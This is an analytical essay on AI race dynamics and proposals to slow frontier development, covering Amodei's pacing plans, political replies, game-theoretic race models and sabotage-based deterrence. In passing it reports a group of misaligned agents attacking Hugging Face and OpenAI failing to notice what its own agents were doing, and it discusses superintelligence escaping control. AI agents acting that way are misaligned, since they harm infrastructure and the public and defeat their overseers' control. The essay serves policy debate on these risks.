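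Anthropic's chief executive proposed an actual slowdown that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models became that capable and spent it on alignment.

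Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the last step depends on China. The second is difficult because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names in its title. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. But a government can bind all the rival companies in its country, while rival countries have no such authority above them.

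In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would do this. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block a model's release or its training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

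### How much time a slowdown would buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports most of these measures but doubts that they go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has pledged to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement.

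Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, but the American lead is a matter of months. A delay of three and a half to five months could use up most or all of that lead. He would therefore have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that Washington was serious. His plan depends on an international agreement to slow down, which the United States would then try hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

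The United States might lose less of its lead than this comparison suggests. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. These points make a delay of a few months look acceptable, but they would not justify one of several years.

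### The replies from Trump and Sacks

On 13 September President Trump dismissed the warnings behind Amodei's first essay as exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for them. He said that America led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

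David Sacks, a White House adviser, attacked the companies' motives. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he described the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the issue, was "orchestrated". On 2 December, after several laboratories had called for limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself.

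Critics of the industry share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf wants public regulation, however, while Sacks was arguing against a plan for it. The worry about motives is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, since requirements such as expensive audits could shut out small competitors. But it is not evidence that the danger is invented, and a waiting period would also hold back the company with the strongest new model.

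Johnson raises the more serious objection by rejecting the assumption on which restraint at home depends. A slowdown could leave Americans worse off if a less careful Chinese laboratory took the lead. The objection is weaker against precautions that take little time. The administration seems to accept some of these. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in late September, recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

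### Spending a lead on safety

A laboratory that is 12 months ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be first, but a two-month lead is too short for that. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this to argue for racing in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. He thought Washington could also use that position of strength to set up an international safety regime.

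Anthropic now holds a version of this view. Its May policy paper, *2028* (2026), recommends that democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. The company argues that if the race were close, laboratories in both countries would release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. To secure that lead, it mainly proposes tighter limits on exports of advanced chips, which Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called the most significant factor that the United States could control.

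This argument holds only if the leader is also the more careful side. Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. But like the published safety grades, this finding is a better measure of how open laboratories are than of how careful they are.

The argument also works only if the leader slows down when the time comes. Commercial competition might prevent that, because if Google is a week behind OpenAI, OpenAI has reason to keep going whatever its lead over a Chinese laboratory. Staying ahead of China therefore protects people only if the United States also has some way to slow all its own laboratories together. Amodei's November proposals would provide one. Trump, who replied that whoever wins AI wins, also calls for staying ahead, but his policy is different because he treats the lead as something to keep rather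 than as time to slow down.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that Aschenbrenner was wrong to assume Washington would make a safety regime an important goal, because they find that the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" with little concern for alignment. They also think he took too much for granted in assuming that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then accept American terms or defeat. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

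### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how racing affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

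A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let the leader be ahead by an amount Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by slightly more than Δ. Its system would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as

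*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore take precautions of up to Δ ÷ *e*, with a maximum of 1. If it takes more, its rival has a reason to cut corners and pass it. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster. The numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
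| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The table gives some support to Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, because a larger lead always makes the leader safer unless the leader is already perfectly safe. But enmity matters just as much, so a lead gained by methods that the other side sees as hostile may not improve safety at all. If a campaign to stay ahead raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would stay at 60 per cent.

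Extra competitors usually increase the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams. If each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best of two teams leads by a third on average, and the best of five leads the runner-up by a sixth. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's skill. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it knows how much caution it must give up to catch up. This result concerns knowledge of skill, so it is not an argument against letting each side check the other's precautions.

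The model has a single finish line, so it leaves out incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test rather than a contest. It also assumes that every precaution slows a laboratory down. Amodei argues that precautions can help a company compete, because talented people prefer to work at responsible laboratories and rivals then copy the practices that attract them. If he is right, a laboratory could be safer at a given speed than the model predicts. Mowshowitz replies that a company that stays at the front to set an example also makes its rivals race faster.

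### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be self-defeating.

They argue that if China believed an American project would soon cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, if the work stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. But the argument assumes that governments are well informed, so China would understand the stakes. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. And China would think it could win only if the race were close, in which case the United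 States might lose.

Even if the United States got past this danger, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving people little time to notice a problem. A project that stayed under control would still give whoever ran it enormous power at home. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's essay by asking why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant.

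Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a *trust dilemma*. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants both to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Reassurance can therefore be enough to prevent a race if each side can verify what the other is doing.

Whether governments are in a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous their leaders think racing is. Say that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government, winning alone with the system under control is worth 10, and a catastrophe costs 50. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth

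10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p*

This is less than 4 only if *p* is above 10 per cent. A president who put the risk at 2 per cent would still want to race, and would face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but their conclusion holds only if leaders believe the combined risk of war and lost control is fairly high.

They also say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so their argument is not a case against American leadership in AI. Anthropic similarly rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But seeking a general advantage and racing to superintelligence are hard to separate in practice, since the same companies, data centres and models serve both.

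### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is a race to superintelligence yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest it is trying to get there first. If China is not racing, an American sprint to get there first could provoke it to start.

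Anthropic describes China's government as highly motivated to make the country the leading AI power and cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can want the best AI for its factories, police and armed forces without making superintelligence its goal. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a state secretly racing to build superintelligence would try to look as if it were not. Outsiders can fairly say only that nobody has shown that China is in such a race, and an unproven race is a weak reason to accept a high risk of losing control.

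Even a country that races alone can end up behind, so Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States act alone in a different way, by paying for alignment research and publishing the results. No government gains from a rival's loss of control, so other countries would have reason to adopt methods that worked. This would reduce the danger abroad without an agreement, as long as the methods did not also make AI systems much more capable.

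### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather prevent a race for AI dominance than try to win it. They argue that no major power would tolerate a rival's bid for dominance. A rival that kept control of its system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, so other powers would have reason to disable the project in either case. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

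A state would begin by spying on its rivals' projects. If it found a destabilising one, it could use insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage the training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's computers or power supply, and its last resort would be a physical strike. Because each government expects this response, none attempts a destabilising project. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the stages of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to show which projects are harmless.

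Under the shared-vulnerability argument, deterrence is attractive because a government would not have to trust its rival's safety practices. It could stop a reckless project even if the people running it believed it was under control. But officials would have to recognise such a project from outside, which is at least as hard as checking that a rival is keeping an agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If OpenAI could miss what its own agents were doing, a foreign intelligence service could too. The threat is also aimed at bids for dominance, but a laboratory can lose control of a system during an ordinary test.

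Sabotage may not work even against a project that spies have found. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and developers could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Yet the larger the prize, the more reliable the threat has to be. Suppose that success is worth ten times as much to a government as it would lose if saboteurs wrecked its project. Making the attempt is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above

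10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91 per cent

If rivals had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the project in time and a 95 per cent chance of disabling it after detecting it, their combined chance of success would be about 90 per cent, which is too low to deter the project. Nuclear deterrence can work with lower odds because the attacker stands to lose its cities rather than a data centre.

Threatening war would put a rival in greater danger, but it would also endanger the country making the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either country might risk war if the rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat may therefore be least believable early on, when sabotage would be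 safest, and most believable in a crisis.

The plan could also lead a government that expected sabotage to hide its most advanced work, spread it over many sites and hurry to finish. Haste would make accidents more likely, and secrecy would make them harder for outsiders to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would reduce these pressures, but inspections require cooperation, which the threat of sabotage was meant to replace.

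Routine sabotage would also make each government more likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. Deterrence of this kind may still be better than an unrestrained race, and states may practise it even if nobody recommends it, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what the other side's laboratories are doing.

### The charge of threat inflation

Rendall and colleagues quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and stand to gain from favourable policies. In August 2026, for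 example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The story has been influential. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. If Chinese leaders conclude from such proposals that they are in a race, they may join it, so predicting a race could help cause one.

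Some of what Americans say about China is true. Chinese state-sponsored groups have used AI to break into foreign networks, and Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the exaggeration is in treating these facts as proof that China plans to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world.

People who want Washington to take loss of control seriously can reply that it acts when an issue is presented as a matter of national security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to get two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours, while bills on AI safety were still waiting for a vote months later. Appeals from AI companies seem to carry less weight. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

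But officials who hear about AI as a contest with China tend to conclude, as Johnson did, that safety rules are a luxury the country must do without. Discussing AI in terms of national security does not have to lead to that conclusion. In a question at the 2025 hearing, Representative Tokuda presented a loss of control as a threat to the country without treating China as its only source.
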